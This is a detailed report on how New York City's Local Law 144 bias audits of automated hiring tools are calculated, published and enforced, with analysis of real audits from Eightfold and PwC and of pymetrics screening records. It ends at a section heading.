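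An embedding ranker produces scores, so the scoring rate is the natural choice when recruiters decide how far down the list to go. If the software itself advances the top 5%, it also selects candidates, so the selection rate would apply. The audit of this more automated product would be more informative, because the auditor would measure results at the cutoff that determines who advances.

The groups come from the EEO-1, a federal form on which large employers report the make-up of their workforce. The auditor calculates 23 impact ratios, one for each of the two sexes, the seven categories of race and ethnicity, and the 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. Comparing the combined groups can reveal a disadvantage specific to one group, such as the disadvantage Wilson and Caliskan found for Black men.

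The rule illustrates the scoring rate with an invented tool that rates 168 applicants for "culture fit". The table shows four of the example's 14 combined groups. The last column, which is not part of the rule, shows what the ratios would be if one more of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men had scored above the median and an applicant from a group outside the table had dropped below it.

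| Group | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio | Ratio after one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men | 4 | 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White men | 20 | 35% | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.25 |

One man's score is enough to lower the Hispanic men's ratio from the highest of any group to below four-fifths, although their own scores have not changed. Every other group's rate is divided by the highest rate, and a very small group can easily have the highest rate by chance.

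### Small groups

To limit this problem, an auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The four men above are 2.4% of the applicants, so the auditor must include their impact ratio.

The rule's other example, a resume screener, shows the disadvantage of leaving groups out. Only one of its 23 impact ratios is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, the 0.789 for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 who applied. They make up 0.7% of the data, so an auditor could omit their ratio.

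Omitting it is statistically reasonable, because selecting one more of the 17 would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But if auditors routinely use the exemption, a tool could disadvantage a small group for years without any audit reporting that group's ratio. The auditor must still justify the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves. The rule doesn't require margins of error, which would show that the ratio for these 17 women is less certain than the same ratio for a group of 400.

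### What employers publish, and the missing pass mark

Before using the tool, an employer must post on its website:

- the date of the latest audit and the date the employer began using the tool
- the source of the data and an explanation of it
- the number of applicants in each group and in the unknown category
- the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios

The employer must keep this information online for at least six months after last using the tool. It doesn't have to name the embedding model or disclose the shortlist cutoff. Without the cutoff, readers can't tell how well a scoring rate reflects the chance of an interview.

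The law sets no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms in its answers to employers that a poor result doesn't oblige them to stop using the tool or take any other specific action. According to the rule, its calculations are consistent with the federal Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, but it adopts only the arithmetic and not the 0.8 threshold. The "culture fit" example includes a ratio of 0.33, with no comment on whether that is acceptable.

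An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 0.33 and comply fully with Local Law 144. It could still be breaking federal, state or city discrimination law, and the published ratio would be useful evidence against it. The fines are for missing audits, publications or notices, and they run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller has called the city's enforcement "ineffective".

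Employers must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using such a tool, with instructions for requesting an alternative selection process. The rule explicitly doesn't require employers to provide one, so this is weaker than the right to "opt out" that the law firm describes.

### Changes in 2026

The city does not appear to have changed the formulas in 2026. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but doesn't change the audits. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their hiring tools because the agency was becoming more aggressive. It lists only two proposed rules, which concern junk fees and AI chatbots.

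A federal proposal could affect the audits. On 21 July 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1 report, which it has required since 1966 (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Local Law 144 has no list of groups of its own and instead refers to the categories that employers are "required to" report on that form. If the requirement ends, an employer could argue that there are no longer any groups to compare. The city could reply that its law adopted the categories as they stood in 2021, but writing them into the rule would be safer.

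### A ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.66 in the top 5%

The scoring rate compares groups at the middle of the ranking, but most shortlists come from the top. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women have scores that follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions of equal spread, and the men's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher. If the cosine similarities for a job have a standard deviation of 0.01, lowering every woman's score by just 0.002 would produce this gap.

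It is easiest to measure the scores in standard deviations and to place zero halfway between the two averages. The men's mean is then 0.1 and the women's is −0.1. Because the groups are the same size and shape, zero is also the median of the whole sample. The share of a group that scores above a cutoff c is

share above c = 1 − Φ(c − the group's mean)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A spreadsheet can calculate it. For the audit, c is 0:

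- Men: 1 − Φ(−0.1) = 54.0%
- Women: 1 − Φ(0.1) = 46.0%
- Impact ratio: 46.0 / 54.0 = 0.85

For an employer who interviews the top 5%, c has to be the score that 1,000 of the 20,000 applicants exceed. Trying different values gives 1.653:

- Men: 1 − Φ(1.553) = 6.02%
- Women: 1 − Φ(1.753) = 3.98%
- Impact ratio: 3.98 / 6.02 = 0.66

So the same scores give a ratio well above four-fifths in the audit but well below it on the shortlist. The table includes some other cutoffs.

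| Candidates advanced | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% (the audit) | 5,398 | 4,602 | 0.85 |
| Top 30% | 3,347 | 2,653 | 0.79 |
| Top 10% | 1,174 | 826 | 0.70 |
| Top 5% | 602 | 398 | 0.66 |
| Top 1% | 126 | 74 | 0.59 |

The ratio falls because, above the median, the number of women at each score drops faster than the number of men. Equal numbers of men and women have the median score, but at the 5% cutoff there are 1.39 men for every woman with that score, and the imbalance keeps growing above it. With these distributions, the ratio drops below 0.8 when the employer advances fewer than about a third of the applicants.

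A gap of about 0.28 standard deviations is the largest that would still give a ratio of at least 0.8 in the audit. The same gap would give a ratio of 0.56 in the top 5%.

The audit can entirely miss a difference in the spread of scores. If both groups have the same average but the women's scores vary 10% less than the men's, exactly half of each group scores above the median and the audit's ratio is 1.00. In the top 5%, the ratio is 0.70 because fewer women have extreme scores in either direction.

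Real similarity scores may not follow a bell curve. The audit can also err in the other direction. If one group submits many incomplete resumes that rank at the bottom, its scoring rate will be low even if its best candidates do as well as anyone else's. An auditor can't calculate the ratio at the cutoff from the scoring rate alone. The rule sets only minimum requirements, so an auditor with the scores could add the ratio for the top 5% in a few minutes.

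### One median for many jobs

The rule defines the median over "the full sample of applicants". This causes a further problem for an embedding ranker when the sample covers several jobs, because cosine similarities depend on the wording of the job description. Scores for a long, detailed description may all be higher than scores for a short one.

Suppose a nursing job attracts 80 women and 20 men, all with scores between 0.80 and 0.90, and a warehouse job attracts 20 women and 80 men, all with scores between 0.70 and 0.80. The combined median is about 0.80, so every nursing applicant is above it and every warehouse applicant is below it. Women's scoring rate is 80% and men's is 20%, so the impact ratio is 0.25, even if the ranker treats the sexes identically within each job.

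Nurses don't compete with warehouse workers, so this figure is irrelevant to anyone's chance of an interview. An auditor could avoid the problem by converting each score into a percentile among applicants for the same job. The rule doesn't require this, and readers can't necessarily tell from a published table of ratios whether the auditor did it.

### What the ratios leave out

The calculation covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it does not measure bias by age or disability. A ranker that put every applicant over 50 at the bottom could have perfect ratios. The EEO-1 form also classifies people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as White, so a penalty for names like Mohammad or Ahmad would be averaged into the results for the White category and might be impossible to see.

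**Job performance.** A New York audit does not have to include evidence that a ranker selects people who can do the job. Impact ratios don't provide that evidence, because a program that sorted resumes at random would also have ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample. Industrial psychologists call evidence that a selection method works *validity*, and the federal guidelines recognise three kinds: scores correlate with performance at work (criterion-related validity), the test samples the tasks of the job (content validity), or the test measures a trait that the job requires (construct validity). Without such evidence, a ranker with a ratio of 0.85 could be finding excellent accountants or rewarding applicants for copying phrases from the advertisement.

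The ratio compares different people with different resumes, so it can't isolate the effect of a name. Measuring that effect means scoring the same resume under different names, which the rule doesn't require.

An audit is valid for a year, and neither the law nor the rule specifies how much a tool can change before it counts as a different tool. A vendor could replace one embedding model with another the week after the audit. The four commercial models that Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested did not all favour the same sex, so the ratios calculated for the old model could be wrong for the new one.

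The calculation includes only people who applied. It leaves out women who didn't apply after seeing an advertisement full of words like "competitive" and "decisive", and people whose resumes a database search ranked too low for an invitation. Better outreach can lower the ratio. If an employer persuades 200 less experienced women to apply and selects few of them, women's selection rate falls, although more women may get interviews than before.

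### Europe, California and Colorado

Other jurisdictions rely more on procedures than on a prescribed calculation. The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The software's provider must manage risks throughout the product's life, test it against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Employers must assign competent people to oversee the system and must tell applicants about its use.

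The provider therefore has to measure something, but the Act doesn't specify an equivalent of the impact ratio or list the groups to compare. Providers of hiring software can also assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. A vendor that builds a ranker on another company's embedding model may struggle to examine the data, since it probably has no access to the model's training text.

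Under the original Act, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in spring 2026 the European Parliament and the member states backed 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring. The later date applies only once the amendment is in force, so employers need to check the current text of the Act.

California's amended employment regulations, which took effect on 1 October 2025, confirm that the state's discrimination law, which also covers age and disability, applies to automated decision systems. They require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. They don't require bias testing, but if an applicant sues, the quality, date and results of any testing can count as evidence, as can the employer's response to the results. An employer that never tested, or that ignored a problem it found, therefore has less evidence to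 offer in its defense.

Colorado's law, as enacted in 2024, required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, adopt a risk-management policy, and assess the system's impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The 90-day requirement would have handled updates better than New York's annual audit does. The legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026, and in 2026 it took up a replacement based on notices, explanations and human review instead of impact assessments. The table uses the 2024 versions of the European and Colorado laws.

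| Law | Measurement by group | Prescribed formula | Pass mark | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Required for sex, race and ethnicity | Yes | No | Required |
| EU AI Act | Testing required, but the provider chooses the metrics | No | No | Not for hiring software |
| California employment regulations | Not required, but testing can count as evidence | No | No | No |
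| Colorado, 2024 version | Impact assessment, with no set measurement | No | No | No |

New York's approach lets an outsider compare two published audits, at least in principle. The other laws cover more traits and more of the system, but two employers could comply with them and produce documents that can't be compared.

### The federal position on adverse impact

Federal law requires no routine bias audit of hiring software, but applicants can still sue over adverse impact under Title VII.

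The June 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel would make such claims much harder to win. Under that opinion, adverse impact is only a means of detecting probable intentional discrimination. A practice need only be a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose, and selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related. Claimants must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and identify an alternative that has less adverse impact and works equally well at no greater cost.

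The opinion also objects to validation studies, the usual way to prove that a selection method is job-related. By its count, the federal guidelines contain 34 essential documentation requirements for criterion-related validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. It concludes that these requirements demand far more than Title VII does. If the courts agreed, a vendor would have much less reason to collect evidence that its scores predict performance.

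The opinion doesn't bind the courts and, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), lacks the force of law. Private and state-law claims also remain (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that 14 state attorneys general issued joint guidance in September defending such claims. The EEOC has sent its proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. New York's formulas would still apply after a withdrawal because the city wrote them into its own rule.

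The opinion's stricter test would make an impact ratio less useful to an applicant and might make a name swap more useful. A ratio of 0.66 doesn't show what caused the disparity, and a vendor could plausibly argue that matching resumes to a job description is related to the job. If swapping names changed the shortlist in one group's favour, the cause would be much clearer, and deleting names before the embedding step would be an obvious alternative. That would cost almost nothing and is unlikely to make the ranker worse at finding accountants. The opinion treats refusing an equally effective alternative as grounds for inferring discrimination.

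The opinion explicitly does not address age discrimination. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed adverse-impact claims under the separate federal law on age. Two federal appeals courts have since held that job applicants, unlike employees, can't bring these claims. New York audits contain no figures on age for older applicants to use in court.

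## What published audits and enforcement records show

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024) describes a search by 155 Cornell University students for the audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to post. The students searched in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They looked the way a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about an automated hiring tool. Only 11 employers had posted both.

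Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. The share for the whole city is probably lower, because Wright and colleagues drew their sample from a list that included employers already known from an earlier search to have published one. Most of the others on the list had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample also represents warehouses and restaurants poorly.

### Why a missing report proves nothing

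An employer with no audit report on its website may be breaking the law, but Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations. The employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It might still be looking for an auditor, or it might have an audit and be keeping it private. It might also have sent its notices by email, or posted everything somewhere hard to find.

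Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law, because nobody outside a company knows whether the law applies to it. When the team emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits the students had missed. The remaining employer said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs.

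### What auditors told researchers

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people working in the new audit business for *Auditing Work*. They sent 42 invitations, and some firms with published audits declined, so the interviews show what kinds of problems occur but not how often.

Auditors had trouble getting data because the law makes employers responsible for the audit, while vendors usually hold the records. Several ran into non-disclosure agreements or had to pressure vendors. The city also gives little guidance on which records to include. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Readers could not detect this from the published ratios.

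The auditors disagreed about what independence requires. Some also sold their clients advice on fixing problems and argued that working closely with a client got them better data. Others thought an auditor should give no advice, and two pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some employers had asked one of their own departments to do the audit because they considered a different department independent enough, but this appears to conflict with the rule on independence.

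Auditors said that people in the industry still inferred missing data on sex and ethnicity from names, although the rule forbids it. One client had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is about half female. Assigning sex to applicants at random in those proportions would give both groups nearly the same scoring rate, however biased the tool is. Other clients collected no data on gender or ethnicity and concluded that their tools therefore couldn't be biased.

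### The 116 audits found by late 2024

The largest collection of published audits is in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has long criticised automated hiring tools. Her team spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report.

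In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. A year earlier, Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. (That is 2.3%, although they also give the share above 0.8 as 96%.) These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios. A complete audit has 23 ratios. If each had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the rest, 41% of complete audits would contain at least one low ratio. Real ratios aren't independent and many audits omit some, but in the same records, nearly all ratios could pass while a large share of audits contain a failure.

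The low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, not from comparing all men with all women. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Among the audits that used test data, Gerchick and colleagues found scores from a random number generator. Such scores produce ratios near 1 for any large enough group, regardless of how the tool treats applicants. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the rule's formula. Four employers (JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington) posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and these audits probably repeat results from the same underlying analyses.

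### Two years of Eightfold's matching model

Eightfold AI sells software that scores how well a candidate's skills and experience fit a role, so its audits are among the most relevant to resume ranking. The table combines figures from BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) and Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026). The percentages of unknowns are calculated from the counts in the two documents.

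| | 2025 audit | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the data | January 2023 to December 2024 | January 2024 to December 2025 |
| Applications with known sex | 21.5 million | 23.8 million |
| Sex unknown | 71% | 76% |
| Race or ethnicity unknown | 79% | 85% |
| Men's impact ratio | 0.960 (printed as 0.932) | 0.962 |
| Lowest ratio by race or ethnicity | 0.957 (Asian) | 0.938 (Asian) |
| Lowest ratio by sex and race together | 0.907 (Asian women) | 0.880 (Asian women) |

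Every ratio is well above 0.8. The samples are also large enough that chance can't explain much, but they consist of applications rather than people, so someone who applied for 30 jobs is counted 30 times.

In Eightfold's own table, 62.1% of Asian women and 64.1% of Asian men reached the median, although the company writes that women scored at higher rates than men in every racial and ethnic group. Asian women also had the lower rate in the 2025 audit, but both audits include the 2024 data, so neither independently confirms the other. The audits don't show why the rates differ. Their figures pool all jobs and customers, so the gap may arise because Asian women and men apply for different jobs.

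The scoring rates are unexpectedly high. At most half of a sample can score above its median, yet nearly all of Eightfold's groups have rates above 62%, and the lowest rate in either audit is 59.9%. Ties are one possible reason, since scores have only 11 possible values, from zero to five stars in half-star steps, and Eightfold's 2026 page defines the rate as the share scoring "at or above" the median. The other possibility is that the median comes from all applicants, including those who didn't state their sex or race, and that the people who did state it scored better than the rest. BABL AI's 2025 report defines the rate as the share above the median, and its rates are just as high. If that definition is accurate, ties can't explain the rates, and the applicants in the table are not typical of those left out.

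How much could the missing three-quarters matter? Gerchick and colleagues suggest a way to calculate the limits, by supposing that everyone of unknown sex belongs to one group:

selected / (applicants + unknown) ≤ group's true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

In 2026, about 8.1 million of 13.4 million applications from men met Eightfold's standard, but another 75.0 million applications had no stated sex. If all of those came from men, the men's true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 94%, depending on how many met the standard. Dividing by the women's rate of 62.8% gives an impact ratio between 0.15 and 1.50.

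Those limits are far too wide to be realistic, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge, because they require every applicant of unknown gender to be a man. Suppose instead that men and women were equally likely to skip the gender question, and that the women who skipped it scored like the women who answered. For the overall ratio to fall below 0.8, fewer than 47% of the men who skipped it would have to reach the median, compared with 60.5% of the men who answered. A gap that large is possible but would be surprising, so the result for men is probably sound. The race figures are based on even less of the data.

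### What a pass means

Eightfold announces its result with "We passed", and BABL AI marks each part of the audit "PASS". The law sets no pass mark, so BABL AI uses its own criteria. It asks the company to justify any ratio below 0.8, so a tool could pass with a ratio of 0.7 and an explanation. Gerchick and colleagues, who cite BABL AI's earlier audits of the same model, found no published BABL AI audit in which a tool had failed in any respect.

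Eightfold also ran the tests itself. For the 2025 report, BABL AI interviewed staff, inspected documents and samples of the data, and watched some of the analysis. The report also passed BABL AI's criterion for accurate calculations, but the printed ratio for men is 0.932, while the printed rates give 0.599 / 0.624 = 0.960. The report also counts 50.9 million applications with sex or race unknown, which can't be right because 60.3 million have race unknown. (It may be the number with both unknown.) Neither error hides any bias, but a reader can find both in a few minutes from the printed figures.

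A more important limit is that the 2025 tests didn't include customer calibration. Customers can calibrate the job requirements, which changes the scores. Jump Trading posts BABL AI's 2025 report on its website, but applicants to the firm can't tell from the tables how many of the roughly 75 million applications were to Jump Trading, or how the firm sets up the tool.

### PwC's ratio of 0.81

The accounting firm PwC (2026) published an audit covering 95,715 records of its own applicants from June 2025 to April 2026. At most 9% of the records are missing from the comparison by sex and at most 13% from the comparison by race, which is far better coverage than Eightfold's.

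| Group | Applications | Passed | Did not pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more races | 3,955 | 86.2% | 13.8% | 1.00 |
| White | 24,464 | 86.2% | 13.8% | 1.00 |
| Black or African American | 6,550 | 83.2% | 16.8% | 0.97 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 6,674 | 80.3% | 19.7% | 0.93 |
| Asian | 41,715 | 70.3% | 29.7% | 0.81 |

None of these results call for scrutiny under the four-fifths rule, even though Asian applicants failed more than twice as often as White applicants. If Asian applicants had passed at the White rate, about 6,600 more of them would have passed. When most people pass, the impact ratio can look acceptable despite a large gap in failure rates, because it compares only pass rates. The table can't show why the gap exists, and differences in qualifications could account for some or all of it.

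It is unclear whether the tool produced these results. PwC says it used historic data because it had not yet deployed the tool at the time of the audit. Either someone ran the tool on old applications, or the outcomes come from PwC's earlier screening process, in which case the audit describes that process. PwC also writes that it will "distribute" the tool, which sounds more like a test for applicants than a resume ranker.

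### What a reader can recover

An applicant who wanted to know whether an embedding ranker had judged their resume would learn very little from either 2026 publication.

| Question | Eightfold AI | PwC |
|---|---|---|
| What does the tool assess? | Skills and experience against a role | Not stated |
| Does it use an embedding model? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Which version of the tool? | Not stated | Not stated |
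| Who did the testing? | Eightfold, with BABL AI checking | An unnamed "independent entity" |
| How many employers supplied data? | More than one, number not stated | One |
| Which jobs? | Not stated | Not stated |
| What share of applicants advance? | Not stated | 78% |

PwC's table at least shows who passed a real cutoff. Eightfold's table covers only the median, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio among candidates with, for example, four or more stars.

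Other vendors disclose a little more about how their tools work. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2024) describes Gem's ranking tool, which uses a large language model to score resumes from 0 to 100% against criteria that the recruiter chooses and weights. This sounds more like a chat model grading resumes than a comparison of two vectors, though the description doesn't rule out embeddings. Curately AI reports that the data for its matching tool had 52,555 rows from 6,811 jobs, with only 756 candidates of unknown sex or ethnicity. That averages fewer than eight rows per job, too few to calculate a meaningful ratio for each one. But the data included the name of each job and company, so the auditor could have ranked candidates within each job before pooling them.

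Gerchick and colleagues had the same difficulty with a larger set of audits. They couldn't identify the job in 62% of them. In 86%, they couldn't identify the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires that date.

### Selective publication

Employers decide whether the law covers them, and they see the audit result before anyone else. An employer with a bad result can withhold it, stop using the tool, or decide that the law never covered the tool.

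Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing an audit at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would be evidence for the plaintiff, so a cautious lawyer might well advise against publishing. Several auditors told Wright and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below four-fifths (0.8). One employer took down its report before the students' search began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't reply to questions, and may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool.

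Published audits can make tools look fairer than they are if employers with good results are more likely to publish. Suppose 200 employers each use one covered tool, and 80 of the tools have an impact ratio below 0.8. If 30 of the 120 employers with good results publish them and 2 of the 80 with bad results do, 94% of the published audits will show a ratio of at least 0.8, although only 60% of the tools have one.

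The filter can't be that strict, since about half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contain at least one low ratio. But it makes averages and trends unreliable. If employers drop their worst tools after an audit, applicants benefit, but the average published ratio rises even if no remaining tool has improved. Some employers also overwrote their old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

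Vendors don't have to publish their bias audits, and those that do often use them as advertising. Eightfold and PwC both publish audits without conceding that the law applies to the audited tools.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. State auditors rang 311, the city's information line, with test complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place and never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and gains from stricter enforcement.)

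The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. These violations are unproven, and some companies may have more than one. The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had compiled, so the review covered only employers that had published something.

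The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources led it to rely mainly on complaints. Complaints were very rare, but that is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law, because trained students often failed to find an audit in half an hour, few applicants know when software has scored them, and most of the test complaints got lost.

The department accepted ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking of them, help from the city's technology office in reviewing audits, and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the possible violations the state had found. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no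 power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors concluded that the department has that power. If the auditors are right, the department could have investigated without waiting for complaints.

When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale reports that under him, the department has more money and staff and a more aggressive approach. It is unclear whether he has acted against an employer over a hiring tool.

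### The case for the law

Before Local Law 144, outsiders had little evidence beyond vendors' assurances and the occasional voluntary audit, such as the one the vendor pymetrics arranged with researchers. There are now more than a hundred audits, and Gerchick and colleagues have put the results into a public dataset. The audits are flawed but still informative. Eightfold might never have published its figures for Asian women without the requirement to combine sex with race, and anyone can now ask PwC about its Asian applicants.

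The auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed mostly liked the law's aims. One compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. Another said the audits led clients to document their AI systems in one place, which gave employees outside the technical team a way to ask questions. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making companies measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them.

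Some employers say they have stopped using the tools in New York. Stopping necessarily reduces algorithmic bias, but applicants benefit only if the recruiters who take over are fairer. No law requires employers to publish impact ratios for recruiters' decisions.

Most of the defects have fairly simple fixes. Both research teams want a central public archive of audits. Wright and colleagues would base coverage on what a tool does, so that an employer couldn't avoid it by describing its process differently. Gerchick and colleagues want disparities reported across the whole range of scores, along with the cutoffs employers use. They also want auditors to report results for people who didn't state their sex or race. Eightfold has scores for the 75 million applications it left out of its gender table, and publishing the scoring rate for those applications would show whether the applicants resemble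 the ones it counted.

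## What records of real screening decisions show

Published audits give totals for each group, but a vendor's files also show what happened to each application. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed such files from pymetrics, whose software screens applicants for large employers. The files cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the contract, pymetrics had 30 days to check drafts for confidential information but could not veto the findings.

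The pymetrics software scores applicants on 12 or 16 online games instead of their resumes. The company designed the games to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The software recommends an applicant if their results resemble the employees' closely enough to score above 0.5.

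On average, the software recommends 58.2% of the applicants for a position. Bommasani and colleagues count the others as rejected, because the average position attracted about 2,400 applications and employers are unlikely to review them all by hand. The researchers had no records of whom the employers interviewed or hired.

### Adverse impact in single positions

Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The impact ratio is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, well above four-fifths. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar pooled figures and also found nothing that would call for scrutiny.

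But applicants compete for one position at a time, and the federal guidelines apply to each job separately. In this invented example, pooling two jobs hides a problem in one of them:

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | 300 of 500 (60%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Warehouse worker | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.00 |
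| Both jobs pooled | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 162 of 300 (54%) | 0.90 |

The warehouse results don't help the Black applicants for the analyst job, but they raise the pooled ratio above the threshold. If the warehouse model recommended 80% of each group, the pooled ratio would rise to 0.96, because two-thirds of the Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where applicants are more likely to be recommended.

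Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, which they checked with this formula:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the rate of the group compared with it, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each, and p is their combined selection rate. A z of at least 1.96 is statistically significant. For the analyst job, p is 342/600 = 0.57 and z is 0.18 / 0.054 = 3.3. With several hundred positions, some will reach 1.96 by chance, so the researchers also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

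| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) would show adverse impact on Black applicants. The percentages cover only positions with enough data on race. The 82 positions are 4.7% of all 1,746, and nobody knows how many of the untested positions would have shown adverse impact.

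The 25.9% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to the 82 positions, not the share that the software unfairly rejected. The software still recommended many Black applicants for those positions. If it had recommended them at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have succeeded, or 7.5% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications.

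The share of applications is so much larger than the share of positions because the 82 positions were popular, with an average of 488 applications from Black applicants, while the other tested positions averaged at most 166. Part of this difference may come from the test itself, which detects a disparity more easily when there are more applicants. For example, if a position recommends 300 of 500 White applicants and 13 of 30 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.72, but the position passes because z is only 1.8.

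Grouping positions by occupation hides adverse impact in individual positions almost as much as pooling all positions does. In business and financial jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.83, although 16 of the 115 positions showed adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation with ratios below 0.8. Its ratios were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, but each figure comes from at most ten positions.

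The researchers found little sign of a problem by sex alone, with adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one. When they combined sex with race, however, they found that 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on their group. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because one of many small groups can easily have the highest rate by chance.

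Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position. New York's rule lets an auditor merge the records of several employers, so an audit of the pymetrics data there could have found no adverse impact.

### The audit that pymetrics paid for

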